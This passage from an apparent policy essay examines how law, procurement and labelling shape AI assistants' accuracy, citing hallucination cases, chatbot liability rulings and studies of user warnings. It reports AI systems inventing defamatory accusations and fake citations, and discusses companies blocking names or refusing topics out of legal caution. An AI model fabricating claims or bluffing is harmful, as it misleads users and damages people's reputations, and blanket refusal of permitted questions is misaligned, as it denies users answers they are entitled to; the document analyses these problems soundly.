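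A Texas case dealt more directly with hallucination. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes, and at least four Texas hospitals used its products. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The state's attorney general investigated and found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

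Pieces, a health care AI company, settled with the Texas Attorney General in September 2024. It denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to clearly explain any accuracy figures it advertises. The agreement lasts five years, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024). According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the case shows that states can regulate AI without passing new laws.

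A rate that low is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours.

The attorney general would have had a much weaker case if Pieces had sold the same software without advertising an error rate. A company that advertises a low error rate therefore takes a legal risk that a rival with a vague slogan avoids. But the threat of an investigation also makes an honest figure more believable, which helps a company that has checked its own.

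### False accusations

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the law doesn't protect a company from claims over text its own AI generates.

OpenAI won the best-known case so far on other grounds. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied with an invented claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious from the start and knew within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial.

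The court gave three independent reasons, which Goldman (2025) quotes and criticises in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before and had read repeated warnings that it might.

The court also ruled against Walters because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and the court refused to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligent in itself. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading", which Walters didn't challenge. Finally, he admitted that he had suffered no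 damage.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. But he points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits over hallucinations are unlikely to succeed. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists harder cases: users who don't know about hallucinations, falsehoods that reach millions of people, and companies that ignore repeated complaints. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google raises at least the last two. Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, stalking and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol. He had brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI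 Defamation Suit* (2026).

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, relying partly on its warnings to users and on the Walters decision. Judge Meghan Adams refused. The Georgia court had ruled in Walters after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and believed, whereas nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw. Starbuck also said he had written to Google's legal department twice before the statements in his suit appeared. If the right people at Google knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice, regardless of the warnings.

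At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly win, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google did anything wrong. Some of Starbuck's evidence is also odd, because it comes from the chatbot he accuses of making things up. He says it admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but it may have made up that figure too.

Other plaintiffs can point to the kind of damage that Walters lacked. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost contracts after customers read in Google search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company tried and failed to correct the error with Google's own tools before suing in March 2025. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that called him a sex offender.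 OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) reports that he lost a concert because of it.

Some disputes may never produce a public ruling. A court sent another American case, *Battle v. Microsoft*, to private arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

### Google's own words

German courts have gone further than American ones. In May 2026, a Munich court ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Two related publishing companies had complained about overviews that linked them to subscription scams. One overview began, "Yes, there are indications of scams", but the first source Google cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers.

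German law normally makes a search engine liable for content on other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a German court held Google directly responsible for claims in an AI overview because Google's system had written new text and the claims appeared in none of its sources.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this defence because the overview read like a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court also said the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link. A company that offers a product to save users research therefore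 can't easily argue that everyone knows to do the research themselves.

The publishers got an injunction under which Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. In June, Google was preparing to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

The ruling leaves large gaps. The publishers had already complained to Google, so the court didn't decide whether Google must check its overviews before anyone complains. A harmless error about a company would probably cost Google nothing. The publishers lost their challenge to the statement that they worked with a debt collector because the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and they hadn't proved it false.

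### What a chatbot tells customers

A business can also be liable when its chatbot misinforms a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction later, which the airline didn't allow.

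Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* reports. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and found that customers needn't check one part of a company's website against another. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

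In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had described its two doctors as specialists, a qualification they didn't have. The clinic's website itself had never made that claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer group that sued. The court still held the clinic responsible, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

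DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports no known comparable American decision as of June. It also describes a California law, AB 316, that stops civil defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

These rulings give businesses a reason to demand accuracy from the developers who supply their chatbots. An airline that has to honour its chatbot's mistakes will want one that refers customers to an agent when its answer might be wrong. This supports Xing's point that high-stakes business customers will pay for caution. But both cases concerned what a company said about its own services. If a customer asks ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares and gets a wrong answer, the airline hasn't promised anything and OpenAI isn't selling the ticket.

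### False personal data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase mistakes without delay. It covers harmless mistakes as well as damaging ones, which makes it broader than defamation law.

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested this principle against OpenAI. In April 2024, it complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong birth date for a public figure, presumably its founder Max Schrems, according to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*. No court would call that defamation, but it may still break the GDPR.

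The group's second complaint was about a much more serious error. ChatGPT had said that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and make it delete the false output and adjust its model. Kleanthi Sardeli, a noyb lawyer, argued that a disclaimer doesn't excuse false personal data (Law Society Gazette, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*).

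Ireland's regulator has since taken over the case, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of this principle, but a company has little to fear from a complaint that takes years to resolve.

Correcting the data is also hard, because a language model doesn't keep a file on each person, as a hospital does, where a wrong birth date could be fixed. It may produce a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The GDPR protects only information about people, so it doesn't cover a false claim that a cream will cure a rash, unless the claim is about someone's own health records.

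### General duties of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must state that level in the instructions. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some AI in products such as medical devices. These requirements normally don't cover an assistant that answers everyday questions.

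No court has had to apply these duties yet. A 2026 amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review. Even once they apply, they might do little for someone harmed by an error. The Munich court observed that the Act lets individuals complain to the authorities, but it didn't treat the Act as a basis for the publishers' claim.

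Article 15 could also reward the wrong behaviour if makers define accuracy as the share of questions answered correctly. By that measure, System B from the earlier example beats System A, despite giving 24 wrong answers. Buyers would see the difference only if makers reported wrong answers and abstentions separately.

China imposes a wider duty on providers of generative AI services offered to its public. Rules in force since August 2023 require them to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required the output to be true and accurate, which no provider could have guaranteed. The final rules require effort rather than a result and set no maximum error rate. They also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese provider may have more reason to worry about giving a true but politically unwelcome answer than about giving a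 wrong answer on tenancy law.

### Flattery and time spent

Some American states have begun to deal with chatbots that flatter users or keep them talking. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to allow outside audits and to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They also warned that such outputs might break existing state laws. The letter can't create a new legal duty, and the attorneys general would still have to prove a violation in court.

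Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part. The law may prevent some of the worst harm, but it does not prohibit an assistant from telling a user that a bad business plan is good.

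### What an error costs

The user with the rash has almost no way to use any of these laws. The wrong answer didn't damage anybody's reputation, misstate personal data or contradict an advertised error rate. If the rash gets worse, the user would have to prove that the answer caused the harm, and the loss might be the price of a tube of cream.

Even serious injuries don't always lead to liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using a guidebook. An American appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. An AI company might be more likely to lose such a case because its own system writes the answers, which was the Munich court's reason for holding Google responsible.

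To illustrate how uneven the resulting incentive is, suppose a company earns one cent whenever its assistant answers a question and nothing when it abstains, and each successful legal claim against it costs $100,000.

| Question | Wrong answers that lead to a successful claim | Average cost of a wrong answer | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this rash? | 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | Whenever the answer has any chance of being right |
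| Does this named person have a criminal record? | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | Only if the answer is more than 99.9% likely to be right |

Neither result is what users need. The company guesses about the rash however low the assistant's confidence is, and refuses to discuss the criminal record even when confidence is 99%. A wrong answer would have to cost the company an average of four cents for it to answer only when confidence is at least 75%. Under existing law, the cost is well below that for most questions and far above it for a few.

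### Disclaimers and refusals

A company can reduce its legal risk without making its assistant better calibrated. It can put "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, which costs almost nothing and drives away few users. But the warning doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt. If courts accept such warnings as a complete defence, they will reward companies for attaching a warning to every answer instead of indicating which answers are uncertain.

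The cases so far don't establish that a warning always protects a company. The warnings helped OpenAI because Riehl had seen them and already knew that ChatGPT made things up. A user who had never noticed a hallucination might have a stronger claim. Air Canada's link to the correct policy didn't help the airline, because the chatbot had already given Moffatt a clear answer.

Expressing doubt about a particular answer should protect a company better than a general warning. If Air Canada's chatbot had said, "I'm not sure whether you can claim afterwards, so please ask before you book," Moffatt would have had much less reason to rely on it. But a hedge is less useful against a defamation claim, since "Walters may have embezzled money" could damage his reputation almost as much as a flat accusation. It is safer for the assistant to say that it found no such allegation, or that it doesn't know.

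A company may also block a subject altogether. In 2023, an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when asked about Hood or several other people, some of whom had complained about false statements. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but it also kept it from saying that Hood had helped expose the bribery and from answering questions about anyone else with his name.

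This is only one example, and other companies may find more precise remedies. But blocking a name is a quick and tempting response to a complaint under defamation law or the GDPR, and it doesn't make the assistant more likely to say "I don't know" about anything else.

Courts could encourage better calibration by looking more closely at what counts as reasonable care. Walters offered no evidence on that question, but a future plaintiff could use results from tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately. If rival assistants usually declined to answer questions about people they had no information about, while the defendant's assistant usually guessed, a court might find the defendant careless. But a plaintiff would still have to notice the error and lose enough to make suing worthwhile.

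## Can public procurement reward accuracy?

A government agency that buys an AI assistant for thousands of staff can act before wrong answers cause harm, whereas someone already harmed by one has to notice it, prove it and sue. The agency can test rival products on questions whose answers it already knows, write an error limit into the contract, and withhold payment if the product exceeds it. It can therefore pay for accuracy even when individual users can't judge it.

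Suppose a pensions agency puts 2,000 old enquiries to Systems A and B from the earlier example. It wants at least 60% of them answered correctly and no more than 5% answered wrongly. A qualifies, while B, which gets 24% wrong, doesn't. (The agency could instead rank the bids with the threshold scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.)

The agency also needs a long test. On 2,000 questions, a product that gets 5% wrong will make about 100 errors, give or take 20, and one that gets 8% wrong will make about 160, so the agency can tell them apart. On 100 questions, they would make roughly five and eight errors, and luck could explain the difference.

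After the purchase, the agency could withhold a fifth of the fee until it had checked a random sample of real answers. That would catch errors nobody had complained about.

### What US agencies must ask vendors

The United States has made truthfulness a condition of federal AI purchases. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

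The words about uncertainty come close to a rule against bluffing, but they refer to gaps in the evidence rather than in the model's knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 didn't have Kalai's birthday, for example, even though reliable information about it is neither incomplete nor contradictory. Inventing a date would break the general duty to be truthful, but it isn't clear that the words about uncertainty would require the model to answer "I don't know".

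The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued them on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or a similar technical summary
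- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask how the developer trained the model to be factual, and what instructions the system prompt contains for responding when information is incomplete. It can request the vendor's own test scores for bias, honesty or accuracy on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". These optional scores are the closest thing in the memo to a measure of calibration. The bias tests are also optional, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the memo as an order to measure and disclose political bias.

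The agency then judges from these documents whether the model complies. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must revise those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one.

The memo gives agencies some financial leverage. It advises them to make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor would then have to pay for removing the system. A footnote lets agencies use the disclosures to compare bids if they say so in the tender. An agency could therefore already favor the bidder whose system gives fewer wrong answers, but it is not required to.

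Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. Contractors objected to its June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a contractor coalition's objection that companies supplying other developers' models can't "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a software company, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's "probabilistic" system does.

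These objections apply more strongly to a promise of neutrality than to an error limit. A reseller can't control how a developer trained a model, but it can test the model on 2,000 questions before selling it. A contract that allows a stated percentage of errors also suits a system that sometimes errs by chance, much as a factory's contract may allow a few faulty parts.

GSA released the final version in September, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, and "must acknowledge uncertainty" in the circumstances that Trump's order describes. Because "must" is repeated before the uncertainty requirement, a lawyer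 could argue that this duty is stricter than the one about accuracy.

The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government can stop using a model at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model's output notably less truthful. To detect such a change, the contractor would need to have measured the model's truthfulness beforehand. But the clause doesn't specify a test or a maximum error rate, so a contractor whose model had always guessed freely would have no decline to report.

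If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor's bill for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the order. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. It also reports that GSA will follow the clause with formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

Other agencies have begun to act on OMB's memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates to help them decide what to ask of vendors, request it in tenders and write it into contracts. Pentagon components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The memo exempts national security systems, but the Pentagon also buys plenty of ordinary office software.

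### Accuracy or political neutrality

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) links neutrality to accuracy, arguing that ideology in AI models comes "at the cost of accuracy". The executive order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate the models private companies sell, but must not itself buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology. Choosing models for the government's own staff avoids many of the free speech problems that a rule for every chatbot would raise.

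The image generator shows that a developer can make a model less accurate by steering it towards another aim. But most hallucinations come from gaps in a model's knowledge, not from ideology, so a perfectly neutral model could invent a court case or a drug dose as often as a biased one. OMB's memo recognises that truth-seeking and neutrality are separate principles, and notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

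Critics welcomed the final clause but still worry about how officials will use it. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could become a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could stretch even the words about accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor, although the shorter clause leaves less room to do so.

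A numerical error limit would give officials even less room to penalize vendors for political reasons. An official who wanted to punish a vendor over its politics could easily claim that it hadn't made "reasonable efforts" to be objective. It would be harder to claim that the vendor had got 9% of 2,000 pension questions wrong if the true figure was 4%.

GSA has a way to produce such figures. Its USAi platform lets agencies try several companies' models and compare them before buying. According to FedScoop, an official gave cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias as examples of what "best" might mean on the platform. Accuracy wasn't among them, though the official said the criteria covered many areas. FedScoop also reported that GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, has said the platform records how models behave, measures bias and gives agencies scores for the models' effectiveness.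 In March 2026, GSA and NIST, the standards institute, agreed to develop more consistent tests for the platform. If those tests count wrong answers and abstentions separately, agencies could start writing limits based on the results.

The European Union has come closer to putting accuracy figures into contracts. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model clauses for AI purchases, which it revised in March 2025. In the version for high-risk systems, the supplier promises an appropriate level of accuracy, and an annex states that level and how to measure it. A public body that uses these clauses can demand a figure before the AI Act's own accuracy duties apply. But the clauses are voluntary, and each buyer must decide what goes in the annex, including whether to set a separate limit on wrong answers.

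### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to write a report for about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report the following July. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found that it was "full of fabricated references". According to Newsday, it cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

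In one email, a senior official at the department listed errors that included three citations of a case called *Amato* under the reference number of an unrelated migration case. She asked for a check of every reference and Deloitte's "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be right (DEWR). In a later letter, the department said Deloitte now accepted that AI tools had probably contributed to the errors. It complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations without mentioning AI (DEWR).

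Deloitte repaid the final instalment, which was just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract, according to CFO Dive. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought it should have repaid everything, according to Fortune (2025). The department said the report's main recommendations still stood. Rudge was less sure, because the way Deloitte had replaced the false references suggested to him that some claims had never been based on solid evidence.

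The department recovered the money without a lawsuit or proof that the errors had injured anyone. In that respect the contract worked better than most laws users could rely on. A large buyer can check what it pays for, but the department accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, and might never have asked for money back if an outsider hadn't read the footnotes.

The refund was also paid by Deloitte rather than by the company whose model produced the false references. It gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy only if consultancies respond by demanding more reliable models, and Deloitte might find it cheaper to have a junior employee check the footnotes. In the week the refund was reported, Anthropic announced that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff.

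SightsIn Plus reports that the department indicated that future consultancy contracts might include stricter rules on AI, but this statement didn't add a contract term. GSA's clause normally wouldn't help an American agency in the same position, because it excludes AI that contractors use internally and don't hand over to the government. The agency would have to add its own terms, such as requiring the consultancy to disclose its use of AI and withholding the last payment until someone had checked a sample of the references.

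### Whether consumers would benefit

Government purchases have changed consumer products before. In 1993, President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, an energy-saving standard. Manufacturers soon sold compliant machines to everyone, partly because a sleep mode cost little and building one kind of computer was simpler than building two. There are several reasons to doubt that accuracy rules for government AI purchases would change consumer products in the same way.

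One limit is the size of the federal market. According to GSA, its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, or roughly one employee for every 300 weekly ChatGPT users. If the government paid $20 a month for each employee, the price of ChatGPT Plus, it would spend $840 million a year. That is a little over a quarter of the annualised revenue from ChatGPT's advertising alone, and several companies would share it.

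The government has been paying far less than that. In late November, GSA's *Buy SI* listed Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency, xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25. If GSA's clause applied to the Gemini order, Google would owe at most about 12 cents for the removal of its system. At these prices, the usual threat of withholding payment puts almost no pressure on Google, though losing the customer would matter more to it than losing the fee.

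Agencies may also find it hard to switch vendors. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Tillipman argues that the cheap offers let staff build their work around a product, so the government has less bargaining power when the discount ends. Newer agreements may help a little. OpenAI now gives agencies half off its usage charges with no minimum spend, and Anthropic gives 40% off. An agency that found one model more accurate could move its work to that model, and the other company would lose revenue immediately.

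Even a much larger government contract might not change what consumers get. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from consumers, and a more cautious assistant would drive away 1% of that revenue, or $100 million. A government contract that requires the cautious assistant would bring in $200 million. If the company had to sell everyone the same product, it would accept the contract and come out $100 million ahead. But if it could build a separate government version for $20 million, it would come out $180 million ahead and leave the consumer product alone. Consumers benefit only if the separate version costs more than the lost revenue, and only if the contract is worth more than that revenue too. (All these figures are invented.)

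Companies already sell separate versions of their AI products to government. GSA's price list includes "Gemini for Government" and "Grok for Government Teams", and its 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered "Claude for Government" (GSA (2025)). These versions may differ from the ordinary ones mainly in security, but a company could also make them express uncertainty more often. OMB's memo lists customisable instructions among the features that agencies may ask about. A company could add a line to the government system prompt that makes the assistant more cautious, and leave it out for everyone else.

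Improvements made through training are harder to confine to the government version. If a developer trained its main model to estimate more accurately whether it was right, every product built on that model could use the ability. The consumer version might still guess, but the company could no longer blame a technical limit. This is probably the best hope for a direct benefit to consumers, and it depends on governments asking for something that instructions alone can't provide. Moon's experiments suggest that calibration meets that condition, at least for small models, because telling them a confidence threshold barely changed when they abstained.

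Other buyers could also copy the government's contracts. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that businesses borrow the structure of GSA's clause, which gives the buyer notice of a new model, access to it and a chance to test it. This is one blogger's advice and doesn't show that businesses are doing so. Zava also warns that a private buyer shouldn't assume it has GSA's bargaining power.

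Governments could help consumers more cheaply by publishing their test results. A pensions agency that has already put 2,000 questions to five assistants could report how often each assistant was right, was wrong or declined to answer, at almost no extra cost, while keeping some of the questions secret. People with pension questions could then see which assistant was most likely to make up an answer, even if they couldn't check the answer themselves.

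## Do warnings, labels and education change what users reward?

Published test results help people choose an assistant only if they see, understand and act on the results. Supporters of labels, warnings and lessons about AI hope these measures would lead enough people to do so that an honest assistant would gain users instead of losing them. In the worked example, System A overtakes System B once users check more than a quarter of B's answers. Users who could see both systems' error counts might switch without checking any answers themselves.

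### Accuracy labels

Erlei and colleagues built an artificial market to test the effect of labels. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

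Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and nobody told the participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which exposed two-thirds of the bad systems. The other third scored as high as the good ones, and represented products that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. A final group, which had nine bad systems, also saw a rating of each system's training data. The score and the rating together identified the good system with certainty.

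The table shows how often a delegated decision would be right under these settings.

| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing among systems with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

With six bad systems, delegating is a better bet than deciding alone only if people can see the scores. With nine bad systems, most of the high scorers are bad, so people are better off deciding alone even when they can see the scores.

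Participants without scores learned little about the market, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Participants with scores delegated about as often but chose better systems, which gave them about one more correct answer per ten decisions when there were three or six bad systems. That gain was almost enough to offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six. With nine bad systems, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

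The fully informed group could have delegated every decision to the one good system, but they delegated only 57.7% and earned nearly a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI. The group had only 30 members, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by a few unusual ones.

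For the argument about competition, it matters more that people chose better systems than that they were reluctant to delegate. The scores changed which product people picked, so a company with a bad product would have lost customers. But the scores were easy to use in the experiment, because people had them when they were choosing and the systems didn't differ in price, speed or manner. Outside the experiment, someone who settled on a chatbot two years ago may never look at a label.

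A label that showed only accuracy would favour System B and reward guessing, so it should show wrong answers too. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence from other markets that labels can work, but that providers respond to whatever the labels measure. Restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display their grades, and customers moved towards restaurants with better grades. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients' choices, but they led some providers to choose which patients they treated. An AI company could similarly have its assistant refuse hard questions, so a good label would also count abstentions.

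### General warnings

Most chatbots already carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases that each fitted two conditions, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Some also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

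These students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people in earlier studies typically gave to advice, so they had little trust for the warning to reduce. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about people who believe whatever a chatbot tells them. It was also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

In a wider review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one experiment they describe, Jessica Bo and two colleagues gave 400 people logic questions and estimation problems along with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the test. But the measures generally didn't make people better at telling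 good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

One likely reason is that the warning repeats what people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings but reacted more favourably to advice to check the results. (Three of the five researchers work at Google, which has its own assistant to label.)

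About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, whereas the FTC's figure is that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. The two figures could be measuring different things, and people may also overstate how careful they are. "At least some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty, which is far below the 25% that System A needs.

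Even people with a lot to lose don't always check what a chatbot tells them. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and by mid-May 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving hallucinated material, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The total suggests that publicity and the threat of punishment haven't solved the problem, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers did check.

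A more prominent warning might work better, but there is little evidence either way. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner or not at all. How much people said the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly between these conditions. The measure was poor, though, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more believable. If many users react that way, warnings could increase their trust in the AI's answers.

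Companies have meanwhile dropped some of their more specific warnings. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025. Only 1% of the outputs from 2025 included a warning that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical guidance. (The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor.)

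General warnings probably wouldn't change which assistant people choose, even if everyone read them, because similar notices on every product give people no reason to prefer one over another.

### Warnings about particular answers

Users can do more with information about where an assistant is likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more of an AI system's errors, across three kinds of task, after reading a description of where it tended to fail. In another experiment, Mark Steyvers and colleagues made a language model's wording match its internal confidence, and people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is the purpose of calibration, and it changes users' behaviour without asking them to distrust everything.

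Links to sources are the most familiar aid of this kind, and the evidence on them conflicts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a large experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows how citations can also backfire. In that study, physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

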